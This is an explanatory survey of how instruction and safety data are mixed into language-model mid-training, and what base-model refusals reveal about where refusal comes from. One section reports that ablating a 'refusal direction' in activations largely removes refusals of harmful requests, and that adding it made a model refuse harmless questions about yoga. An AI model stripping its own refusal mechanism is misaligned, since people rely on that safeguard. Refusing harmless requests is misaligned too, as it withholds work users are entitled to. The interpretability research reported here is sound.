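# Instruction and safety data in mid-training, and what base models can show about the origin of refusal

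## Base models, mid-training and the claim that refusal comes before safety tuning

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, books and code. They then train it again, usually on much less material, to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse requests that could help someone do harm. Researchers commonly treated refusal as a product of this second round of training, but since 2024 some have reported that models refuse before it begins.

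The strength of this evidence depends on what data the models had already been trained on. Many developers now add question-and-answer examples, chat transcripts and in some cases safety examples near the end of pretraining, and still release the result as a "base model". A refusal from such a model could come from ordinary human writing or from examples created to teach refusal.

### The stages of training

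Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really follows becomes more probable. For a document of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and parameters $\theta$, the quantity that training pushes down is the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

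The loss formula does not depend on where a document came from. It applies in the same way to a bread recipe and to a written-out exchange in which a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock and an assistant declines, because both are strings of tokens. From the exchange, the model learns, among other things, that an apology tends to follow a request of that kind.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how the team added conversations it had built for fine-tuning to the pretraining data. The conversations cover mathematics, code, chat, tool use and safety, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the answers. The team converted each conversation to plain text, either with role labels or as an interview, a screenplay or a sectioned document. This produced 32.2 million documents, or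 79.5 billion tokens.

Towards the end of the run, developers lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Lowering it towards zero is called annealing, cooldown or decay. In the simplest version, it falls linearly from a peak $\eta_{\text{peak}}$ to a final value $\eta_{\text{end}}$ over $S$ steps, so that at step $t$ it equals $\eta_{\text{peak}} - (\eta_{\text{peak}} - \eta_{\text{end}})\,t/S$. Developers tend to save their best data for this phase. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the data shifting from general web text to a smaller, cleaner mix rich in code, science and reasoning while the learning rate drops from its plateau to almost zero.

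Mid-training is this late phase of next-token training on a smaller, curated mix. Post-training follows, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example responses. This minimises the same loss as before, but developers commonly compute it only on the response tokens and wrap each exchange in a chat template, the fixed markup that separates user from assistant. Preference training and reinforcement learning come next and use different objectives.

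A base model is a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that a developer releases as the product of everything before what it declares to be post-training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) gives the standard definition, a raw model without additional optimisation for following instructions or for safety, but warns that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on the outputs of other language models.

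The token counts below give a sense of proportion. They come from *K2-Horizon*, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one of two surveys of the field that appeared in 2025.

| Model | General pretraining | Mid-training or annealing | Separate long-context stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
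| MiniCPM | 1 trillion | 20 billion | none | Mo and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | three runs of 50 billion, averaged | none | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
| Olmo 3 | up to 5.9 trillion | 100 billion | 50 or 100 billion | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Nemotron-4 | 8 trillion | 1 trillion | none | Mo and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 30 trillion | 5 trillion | about 500 billion | Mo and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 22 trillion | 1.9 trillion | inside mid-training | *K2-Horizon* |

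Mid-training thus ranges from under 2% of the size of general pretraining (Olmo 3) to about a sixth of it (Qwen3). Even a small mid-training mix can contain many refusals. If one token in a thousand of a 100-billion-token mix belonged to a refusal, the model would train on 100 million tokens of refusals, or about a million refusals of 100 tokens each. Mo and colleagues note that small fractions of mathematics and code in OLMo 2's mid-training mix produced disproportionate gains. Whether refusal data has a similarly disproportionate effect is an empirical question.

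Developers disagree about what "mid-training" means, which the table doesn't show. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) notes that the term has no standard definition. Its working definition is any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised data with general text, and is usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. It calls a phase with no general text continued pretraining. The other 2025 survey, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), lists how developers use the term. For Phi-3.5 it covers multilingual and long-context data, for Yi-Lightning a controlled shift in the data distribution, and for OLMo 2 annealing together with a new data mix. Two developers can therefore train on the same examples with the same loss at the same point in training and assign them to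 different stages. Outsiders often cannot check, because frontier models now include mid-training but little is published about how developers build it, as *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) notes.

### Why instruction examples moved earlier

Instruction data, examples that pair a request with a response, used to be reserved for fine-tuning. The reasons for moving some of it into mid-training are mostly practical. Tu and colleagues report that including it as around 1% of training samples substantially reduces the amount of instruction tuning a model needs later and makes reinforcement learning more effective. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) offers a reason for the second effect. Reinforcement learning amplifies a model's own successful attempts, so it helps most on tasks close to what the model can already do, and mid-training can supply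 the missing skills. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data in Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare the model for post-training.

Benchmark scores are the other reason to include instruction data in mid-training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The largest K2-Horizon model averaged 85.2 on it after the first of its four mid-training stages and 92.1 after the last, before any post-training. Four post-trained models from other developers scored between 91.4 and 94.3 in the same comparison. The K2 team credits the early instruction data, but declines to compare its intermediate checkpoints directly with other developers' models because the checkpoints have an advantage over ordinary base models and a disadvantage against fully post-trained ones.

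Studies differ on how much instruction data helps in mid-training. Mo and colleagues call its role there uncertain. MiniCPM's developers found it more effective there than in fine-tuning alone, and DeepSeek's found that five million instruction samples late in pretraining gave gains comparable to those from fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of several mid-training mixes, using models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters pretrained on 128 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss after later fine-tuning. Code in mid-training cut the 1-billion-parameter model's loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888. FLAN, a large collection of instruction examples, barely changed the loss on four different tasks when it made up 5% of the mix. These models are small, and loss on a fine-tuning set does not measure whether a base model follows or refuses instructions, so the result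 is better evidence about the practice's efficiency than about its side effects.

The DeepSeek observation is the most interesting one for the origin of refusal. If instruction examples have about the same effect in pretraining as in fine-tuning, we can infer little about what a model has learned from whether it has been fine-tuned.

### Measuring refusal

A model refuses when it declines to do what a prompt asks. The refusal rate is the share of prompts in a test set that the model declines, and the easiest way to measure it is to search the model's responses for stock phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, count a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "As an AI".

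This goes wrong in predictable ways. In one of their examples, the completion includes a refusal phrase and then outlines how to break into a chemical or biological laboratory. They therefore add a second score from Meta's Llama Guard 2, a model that judges whether the completion is harmful. Base models also present the opposite problem. They may repeat the request or drift into unrelated text, which is harmless but not a refusal, so a harmfulness score alone will overstate how often they refuse.

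A phrase list also cannot distinguish a model that says "I can't help with that" because it lacks knowledge from one that says it for safety reasons. The two kinds of refusal may overlap inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a shared commitment to declining, which the model then specifies as knowledge-based or safety-based.

Researchers also look for refusal in a model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a prompt. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the average activation for each set. Write $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(p)$ for the activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ on prompt $p$. The refusal direction is the difference of the two means:

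$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(p).$$

The positions $i$ run over the template tokens that follow the instruction, just before the model begins its reply. Every layer and position yields a candidate vector, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set, both when removed from the activations and when added to them. Removing the direction replaces each activation $\mathbf{x}$ by $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$, where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length one. Across 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, this largely eliminated refusals of harmful requests. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ caused refusals of harmless requests, and one model declined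 to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

A difference of means can be computed for any two sets of prompts in any model, including one that has never refused anything. Finding a refusal direction in a base model therefore shows, on its own, only that the model represents harmful and harmless requests differently. Arditi and colleagues caution that their directions could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions. To connect a direction with refusal, researchers have to intervene on it and show that the model's refusal behaviour changes.

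### Three versions of the claim

Base models refuse some harmful instructions outright, according to 2024 work cited in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). The older argument was that pretraining teaches a model to continue text from the internet, and the model refuses after developers fine-tune it to be helpful and harmless, so the fine-tuning must have taught it to refuse. Arditi and colleagues open their paper with roughly this picture, but they report in an appendix that the refusal direction is already present in base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that post-training changes this direction, and that the base model's version has only limited effect when transferred to the post-trained model. Refusal in base models and refusal in the finished assistant may therefore be related without being the same mechanism.

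"Base models already refuse" can mean at least three things, and they need very different evidence.

The weak claim is that a released base checkpoint refuses some harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can test this without knowing anything about the training data. A careful test would use several prompt formats, because the wording around a request strongly affects what kind of text a base model produces. It would also include harmless requests to see whether the model refuses selectively.

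The middle claim is that refusal arises without curated instruction or safety data. Testing it requires more than a model's weights. It takes either a checkpoint from before such data entered the mix, along with a corpus that outsiders can search to confirm the data's absence, or two training runs that differ only in whether they include the data. A stage-1 checkpoint, which the developer saves after general pretraining and before mid-training, is the natural candidate, but the stage name doesn't prove that the model saw no such data. K2-Horizon's pretraining included its fine-tuning conversations, so its checkpoints from before mid-training may have seen at least as much of this data as another family's from after it.

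The strong claim is that refusal arises from human-written text alone. Testing it requires a corpus without chatbot output, either collected before such output spread across the web or cleaned with a filter whose misses have been measured. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* names davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, as a relatively clean example from before alignment, but outsiders cannot search its training data. A controlled training run would be better evidence than any cutoff date if removing human refusals from a clean corpus made the model refuse less.

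Evidence for the strong claim would establish the other two as well. Evidence for the weak claim does not travel upwards.

### What a base model's refusals can and cannot reveal

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on six trillion tokens of web text and saves a copy. The developer then anneals the model on 100 billion curated tokens, including several thousand exchanges in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The developer saves a second copy and publishes it as the base model. Supervised fine-tuning comes afterwards. A researcher tests the published model, finds that it refuses 40% of harmful prompts, and concludes that refusal precedes safety tuning.

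The conclusion is correct as the developer uses the terms. But the model had already trained on refusals, with the same next-token loss that fine-tuning would later use. If the developer had published the first copy as the base model and called the annealing run "fine-tuning, part one", the second copy would have had the same weights and declined the same four prompts in ten, but the researcher would have attributed the refusals to fine-tuning. The experiment shows only that the refusals appeared before the stage the developer calls fine-tuning. It can't identify their source, because a second developer who left every refusal out of the curated mix might have obtained the same four in ten from web text alone.

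Instruction data in mid-training is a confound, but its presence does not show that the refusals came from mid-training. A mix of mathematics problems and coding tasks, for example, may contain no refusals. Training on thousands of requests that all receive helpful answers could even make a model more compliant. A third possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that training on dialogue makes the model more likely to reply as an assistant, and so brings out a tendency to refuse that it had already learned from web text. Refusals would then rise during mid-training even though mid-training had not taught them. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to know what the curated mix contained or train a model without it.

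Refusals can enter the training data before post-training by four routes:

- People decline things in writing, in forum replies, advice columns, fiction and customer-service exchanges, and web crawls collect what they wrote.
- Users post chatbot conversations online, refusals included, and later crawls pick them up as ordinary web pages.
- Developers generate or rewrite pretraining text with models that already have safety training, and those models' habits of declining can come along with the text.
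- Developers add curated instruction or safety data on purpose, some of which consists of refusals.

The last route can measurably change a base model. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested a method that adds safety reflections to pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts on which an attack works) was 9.89% for the ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% for models trained with two versions of the method.

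Refusals that came only from human writing would support the strong claim. Refusals that came from leaked chatbot text would refute the strong claim but not the middle one. So would refusals that came from synthetic text, if nobody had curated it as instruction or safety data. That condition can be hard to apply in practice. K2-Horizon's safety conversations are curated examples with mostly machine-written answers, rendered as plain text and stored with the pretraining data, so they belong to both the third and fourth routes.

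## What developers disclose when the training data is closed

Outsiders cannot search the training data of Qwen, Gemma or Llama. The developers publish the weights and describe the data in technical reports and model cards, often in a few paragraphs. These descriptions help trace the origin of refusal if they say that the base model was trained on instruction data, safety data, or text written by an aligned model (one already trained to be helpful and to refuse). If a developer mentions none of these, readers learn very little about whether the training data included them.

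### Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team has put instruction data into pretraining since its first models. To justify this, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, cite earlier research showing that multi-task instructions improved a model's performance on tasks it had seen few or no examples of. They removed any instruction sample that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark's test set, but they don't give the size of the instruction dataset.

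Qwen2's developers continued the practice. In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) write that they integrated "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining to improve in-context learning and instruction following. They also used existing Qwen models to filter out low-quality text and to write new pretraining text. They call the base models "pre-trained but unaligned to human preferences" and mention safety examples only under post-training. They don't say whether any responses in the instruction data decline a request, or when that data entered pretraining, so even an early checkpoint might have been trained on it.

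The pretraining set grew from 7 trillion tokens for Qwen2 to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. Qwen2.5 models produced part of the last increase. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how they cleaned up text extracted from PDF-like documents and wrote trillions of further tokens as textbooks, question-answering, instructions and code snippets. It does not specify whether the models were base or chat versions. Chat versions seem more likely, since the work consists of following instructions.

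Qwen3's developers also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for educational value, subject and safety, to help with filtering and mixing. Developers can use safety labels to decide whether to drop a document, use it less or keep it, and the Qwen3 team doesn't say which it did. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, relies mainly on the Qwen3 report and gives Alibaba a score of 0 on disclosure of how it acquires data.

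*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of a Qwen mid-training mix, though for a coding model. The team mid-trained an existing base model on trillions of tokens, most of them natural data such as code from GitHub. A chat-tuned model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, rewrote web pages into clean documents, wrote question-and-answer pairs, and acted as the coding agent whose recorded sessions went into the mix. The team also added a small amount of instruction-following data to monitor performance on downstream tasks before fine-tuning. Some of the code-completion examples use the chat format. The report mentions safety behaviour only when describing the fine-tuning data.

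This mix may work against refusal because the team discarded agent sessions that ended in task failure. An agent that declined its task would presumably have failed it, so the remaining sessions probably contain a lot of compliance and very few refusals.

Newer base models have confusing labels. On the model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, Qwen describes the checkpoint as "pre-trained only" but gives its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The stage label may just be boilerplate, since Qwen also uses it for the Qwen3.8 flagship. Qwen also says it trained the control tokens, which mark the start and end of a chat turn, so that users could fine-tune efficiently with the official chat template. The model has therefore presumably seen some text in chat format. A user who wanted a clean starting point asked Qwen whether the checkpoint had received instruction tuning, safety alignment or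 mid-training on assistant responses.

The sources on the Qwen3.8 generation add little about training data. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) covers architecture, optimisation and training stability, and its outline has no section on data. The news article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists that model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

### Gemma

Google's Gemma team describes safety in pretraining as removing text. *Gemma* (2024) reports that, for the first models, the team used hand-written rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content and reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". The team also gave more weight to "relevant, high-quality data" towards the end of training, which could mean textbooks as well as instruction examples. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports the same filtering. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable"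 safety filtering, meant to make both the pretrained and the fine-tuned checkpoints less likely to produce harmful content. The team then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to steer only the fine-tuned models.

Gemma 3 has a further complication. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that Google distilled it from an unidentified larger model during pretraining as well as afterwards. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token. If $q$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $v$ runs over the vocabulary, a simple form of the loss is

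$$L_{\text{distil}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} q(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \, \log p_\theta(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a forum page contains a request for a dangerous recipe, followed by the recipe. Ordinary training teaches the model to predict the recipe. In distillation, a teacher with safety training might assign much of its probability to an apology there, and the student would learn to apologise even though the page contains no apology. Searching the corpus would not reveal this. Whether it happened to Gemma 3 depends on whether the teacher had safety training, and Google didn't identify the teacher.

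Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card lists pretrained and instruction-tuned variants of the newest Gemma generation. In its public summary of the training data, Google gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, so the web text very likely includes chatbot conversations unless Google removed them. Gemma 4 is therefore a poor candidate for testing whether refusal arises from human writing alone. AIAL graded Google's summary C in its evaluation, *gemma 4*.

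### Llama 3, MiniCPM, Yi-Lightning, DeepSeek and EngGPT2

Developers are most explicit about the instruction data they use in the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. MiniCPM's developers named their datasets. Mo and colleagues list SlimOrca, OssInstruct, UltraChat and EvolInstruct among the instruction data in MiniCPM's decay phase, along with question-and-answer pages from Stack Exchange. UltraChat and SlimOrca are public and consist largely of answers from OpenAI's chat models, so MiniCPM is a disclosed case of training on both instruction data and text from an aligned model. Outsiders can search these datasets for refusals, but they can't tell which examples the developers dropped before training.

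Yi-Lightning's developers ended pretraining with a "fast-decay" stage that took up 12.5% of all tokens. Mo and colleagues report that this stage used more high-quality data and introduced "early instruction-tuning adaptation". The phrase establishes that the stage included instruction data but gives little other detail, so the instruction examples could have made up any fraction of the stage's tokens.

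Mo and colleagues break down the data for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 by subject: half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Meta's developers gave the best sources more weight during annealing, which covered only the final 40 million tokens. Instruction data is not one of the categories, but the breakdown cannot rule it out, because a mathematics problem with a worked solution could count as both reasoning and instruction data. Both Llama 3.2 models that *The Future of Facts* compares started from Llama 3.1 8B, so their training history includes all of that model's data.

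DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and then went through two runs of 60 billion tokens each to lengthen its context. Mo and colleagues list code, mathematics and fill-in-the-middle examples for the model, but no instruction data. DeepSeek's researchers knew from their own earlier experiment that adding instruction samples late in pretraining works about as well as fine-tuning. They may have decided against using such samples in V3, or used them without reporting it.

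*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla et al., 2026) describes an Italian model with a separate mid-training phase for curated reasoning data. The paper places the formal adoption of a chat template in post-training, but it attributes the low hardware efficiency of mid-training partly to "masking strategies", which exclude some tokens from the loss. Developers often mask the user's turns in conversations, so the masking could indicate dialogue data. This is weak evidence, because the Qwen team also masks repetitive stretches of ordinary code.

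### Agent traces in GLM, Kimi and Nemotron

By 2026 several developers were using mid-training to prepare models to work as agents. Singhal and colleagues, at NVIDIA, summarise what two of them have disclosed. GLM-5's mid-training used about 1.55 trillion tokens, including 160 billion built from about ten million pairs of software issues and their fixes. Kimi-Dev's used about 150 billion tokens of code changes, commit histories and synthetic agent interactions. The synthetic interactions suggest that a capable assistant model wrote part of Kimi-Dev's data. These descriptions don't show whether either mix included safety examples.

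NVIDIA discloses much more about its Nemotron models. According to Mo and colleagues, Nemotron-4's late phase already contained a small portion of question-and-answer "alignment examples". For Nemotron 3.5, Singhal and colleagues made agent traces 10% of the mid-training mix, or about 50 billion tokens in a run of 500 billion. The traces came from over a million recorded sessions and were formatted with the Nemotron chat template. Singhal and colleagues reserved the best sessions for fine-tuning and used others in mid-training, so the two stages drew on similar material. As at Qwen, the filters removed unfinished sessions, which would tend to remove refusals too.

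This mid-training started from finished base models. A Nemotron checkpoint would have been trained on these sessions in that form only if it was saved after the mid-training, which included a great many of them.

NVIDIA also publishes part of its pretraining data, including a collection called Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a project that trained text-diffusion models, explains that the collection contains data in the style of fine-tuning examples, which NVIDIA released for blending into pretraining. The project used it that way, and the collection's code portion made up 12% of the project's training tokens. Researchers can count the refusals in this collection, which they can't do for Qwen's instruction data. They can also do this for nearly all the training data of fully open model families such as OLMo.

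### Removing harmful text and adding refusals

Filtering is by far the most common safety measure developers report for pretraining. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and sorted their methods for removing harmful text into eight strategies. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) treats filtering separately from augmentation, in which developers add data to make a model safer. When developers write that they made pretraining data "safe", they usually mean they filtered it.

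To see roughly whether filtering could make a base model refuse, suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages in which someone asks for something harmful. An answer follows in 600 of them, a refusal in 30, and something else, such as a joke or a change of subject, in 370. A model that reproduced these frequencies would refuse 3% of the time. The table compares how different interventions would change these invented numbers.

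| Intervention | Answers | Refusals | Other | Share that refuse | Refusals per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 30 | 370 | 3.0% | 5 |
| Remove 90% of answers | 60 | 30 | 370 | 6.5% | 50 |
| Remove 90% of answers and of refusals | 60 | 3 | 370 | 0.7% | 5 |
| Add 500 refusals | 600 | 530 | 370 | 35.3% | 88 |

A filter that removes harmful answers raises the refusal rate without adding any refusals. A filter that removes passages by subject lowers the rate because it removes refusals as well as harmful answers: a refusal to explain bomb-making still mentions bombs. Real models generalise across passages instead of counting them, so the table shows only the direction of each measure's effect.

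After filtering, a model may know less about the subject and give a vague or wrong answer, which a harmfulness judge could mistake for caution. Added refusals instead teach the model to refuse in typical wording, and leave its knowledge intact.

The effect of filtering also depends on which harms the filter targets. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a harmful-content filter that mainly removed sexual material and personal data, with detection of individual harms planned for later. Such a filter would have little effect on a model's answers about weapons. Beam's developers handled safety behaviour separately, by training a second model on safety data after pretraining and distilling it into the final one. According to *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), Meta's developers chose not to filter unsafe content comprehensively for Llama 2. The same survey cites a finding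 that biased text in pretraining can help a model recognise bias. If harmful text similarly helps a model recognise harmful requests, heavy filtering could make a base model worse at telling which requests to refuse.

A base model that refused because of filtering would still satisfy the middle claim, since its training data included no instruction or safety examples. It would be questionable support for the strong claim because, although humans might have written all the text, the developers would have chosen it partly to make the model safer.

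### The case for calling it pretraining

Developers have decent reasons to call these models pretrained. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen2 as trained by next-token prediction, and the instruction data went through the same objective as the rest of the corpus. The web already contains many questions followed by answers, so a curated set is a cleaner version of similar material. The stated aims concern capability, namely better performance from few examples and early monitoring of progress. By "unaligned", the Qwen team plausibly means that the base model has had no training on human preferences, which could be true even if it was trained on some instruction data.

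Developers also limit how much synthetic and chat-formatted data they use. The Qwen3-Coder-Next team tried to use only as much synthetic data as the model needed to perform common tasks reliably. Singhal and colleagues kept chat-formatted traces to 10–15% of the mix, because too much data resembling fine-tuning examples can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning.

These are fair reasons for the name, but they don't help explain the origin of refusal, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss. On their agent traces, Singhal and colleagues computed the loss only on the assistant's turns, excluding user messages and tool output, as developers usually do in fine-tuning. These traces make up a tenth of the mix, and their format and objective match those of fine-tuning. The difference from fine-tuning is that the model also trains on ordinary code and text at the same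 time, which make up the other nine-tenths.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Summaries of developers' reports can omit details about training data. Qwen3's developers list "instructions" among the formats of their synthetic text, but Mo and colleagues' summary of Qwen3's three training stages mentions synthetic data without mentioning instructions. Someone who relied on the summary could conclude that Qwen3 saw no instruction data before post-training. In the full-stack safety survey's table of safety measures, a dash means only that a developer's report does not mention the method.

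How much silence should count depends on how often developers who use such data fail to mention it. Suppose a reader starts out undecided, at 50%, on whether a base model saw safety examples, and believes that four in five developers who include them would leave them out of the report. A developer who included none would almost always be silent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model saw no safety examples, given silence, is

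$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.56.$$

When a developer doesn't mention safety data, the reader's confidence that the mix contained none rises from 50% to 56%. It would rise to 83% if only one in five developers who included such data would stay silent about it. For closed data, 56% seems closer, since developers publish so little about their mid-training mixes and can easily leave out a few thousand safety examples among a trillion tokens.

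An explicit denial would be much stronger evidence if it covered instruction data and model-written text as well as safety examples. The user who wrote to Qwen about the 9-billion-parameter base model asked for roughly that, adding that "a high-level clarification would be enough".

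## What fully open training mixes contain

Developers of fully open models publish their training data, recipes and intermediate checkpoints as well as their weights, so anyone can search the data for refusals. With closed data, researchers have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text, which works poorly. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods for doing this on OLMo 2 models, where they could check the results against the open training data. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best methods averaged 0.68. When the two groups of texts also differed in ways unrelated to training, such as their date, some scores shifted by up to 0.42.

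Someone with a public set of refusals would therefore struggle to show that Qwen was trained on it. For OLMo 2, a text search would show whether the model was. Shi and colleagues indexed its whole training corpus and looked up every 13-token sequence from each candidate text. Texts they accepted as coming from outside the training data still shared an average of 5.3% of their sequences with it. Almost all the sequences in a text the model was trained on would match.

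### OLMo 2: instruction data but no safety dataset

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained OLMo 2 in two stages, first on mostly web text and then on a curated mix. About 95% of the first-stage data for the 7-billion-parameter model comes from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists the rest as code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedias. None of these sources is an instruction or safety dataset.

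The web portion can also contain very little ChatGPT output. DCLM uses only pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected before 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Some of the smaller sources run a few months later, and the arXiv papers go up to April 2023. A stage-1 checkpoint of OLMo 2 is therefore good for testing the middle claim and reasonable for testing the strong one. The main reservations are that machine-written text was already on the web before ChatGPT, and that DCLM's quality filter favours pages that resemble instruction data.

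Ai2 drew the mid-training data from Dolmino Mix 1124, a pool of about 843 billion tokens. The pool includes 17.0 billion tokens of FLAN, which Google researchers built by putting existing language benchmarks into instruction templates. A typical example might give a film review, ask whether it is positive, and supply the benchmark's label as the answer. FLAN makes up between 11% and 17% of each mid-training sample, depending on the sample's size. That is about 8 billion tokens in a 50-billion-token sample and about 33 billion in the 300-billion-token sample. Ai2 used the 300-billion-token sample for the larger models, so they were trained on each FLAN example roughly twice.

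FLAN is instruction data by any definition, but it is an unlikely source of refusals because benchmark questions normally have answers, which the templates supply. The pool's 1.26 billion tokens from Stack Exchange are also unlikely to contain many refusals. According to Shi and colleagues, Ai2 kept only questions with at least three votes and answers with at least five. A reply that merely declined to help would rarely get five votes. The pool contains no safety dataset.

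OLMo 2 is a useful intermediate case because its finished base models trained on a lot of instruction data, but Ai2 lists no source designed to teach refusal. If a finished model refuses more than its stage-1 checkpoint, curated safety examples are an unlikely explanation. The extra refusals could come from better recognition of requests, the instruction format, or the lower learning rate at the end of training.

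### Olmo 3: task data held back, then added

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 made it an explicit rule to reserve structured "task" data, such as question-and-answer pairs and chats, for the stages after stage 1. They explain that most task datasets are too small to matter among trillions of tokens, and that task data raises benchmark scores so much that it makes other data sources hard to compare. The 5.9-trillion-token stage-1 mix consists of web pages, scientific PDFs, code, arXiv papers, mathematical web pages, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

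Olmo 3's stage-1 checkpoint comes close to what the middle claim requires, because outsiders can check this policy against the corpus. It is further from what the strong claim requires, because the web pages run to 31 December 2024 and so cover two years in which people posted ChatGPT's answers online. Ai2 also selected among these pages with a quality classifier whose positive examples included chatbot conversations.

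Mid-training then added a great deal of task data. The table groups the sources of the 100-billion-token mix, Dolma 3 Dolmino, by kind.

| Kind of data | Billions of tokens | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and PDFs | 32.4 | High-quality Common Crawl pages, a science-heavy crawl, scientific PDFs |
| Code | 20.0 | Half from GitHub, half Python rewritten by a model |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 | New problems, rewritten web pages |
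| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 | Reddit threads turned into quizzes, questions about Wikipedia passages |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 | Nine sets of worked-out thinking, mostly on mathematics and code |
| FLAN | 5.0 | The same subset as in OLMo 2 |
| Tülu 3 fine-tuning data | 1.1 | Chats and instructions that Ai2 had collected for post-training |

Ai2 labels about 57 billion of these tokens as synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the Reddit quizzes, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote many of the reasoning traces, and Qwen models rewrote the mathematics and the Python. All of these models have had safety training, but most of this text is unlikely to contain refusals, because a model rewriting a Python file or a calculus page has little reason to decline.

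Ai2 also filtered the traces it took from other projects, running safety checks and removing traces in which the writer openly referred to itself as a language model. Such a filter would catch a trace that began "As an AI language model, I can't", and so make refusals rarer. Ettinger and colleagues don't describe the same filter for the Tülu 3 data.

Questions and answers, reasoning traces and instruction data total about 28 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the mix. Nearly all of it shows a request followed by a helpful response, which would tend to offset the effect of any refusals in the data.

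### Blank lines instead of chat tokens

Fine-tuning data usually marks each turn of a conversation with special tokens, and Ai2 tested whether to keep these tokens in mid-training. It ran "microanneals", short training runs that typically mix 5 billion tokens of the data being tested with 5 billion tokens of web text, on three versions of the Tülu 3 data. It then scored the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict the input or output of a piece of code.

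| Format of the Tülu 3 data | GSM8K | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|
| No chat template | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Chat template written in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Chat template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

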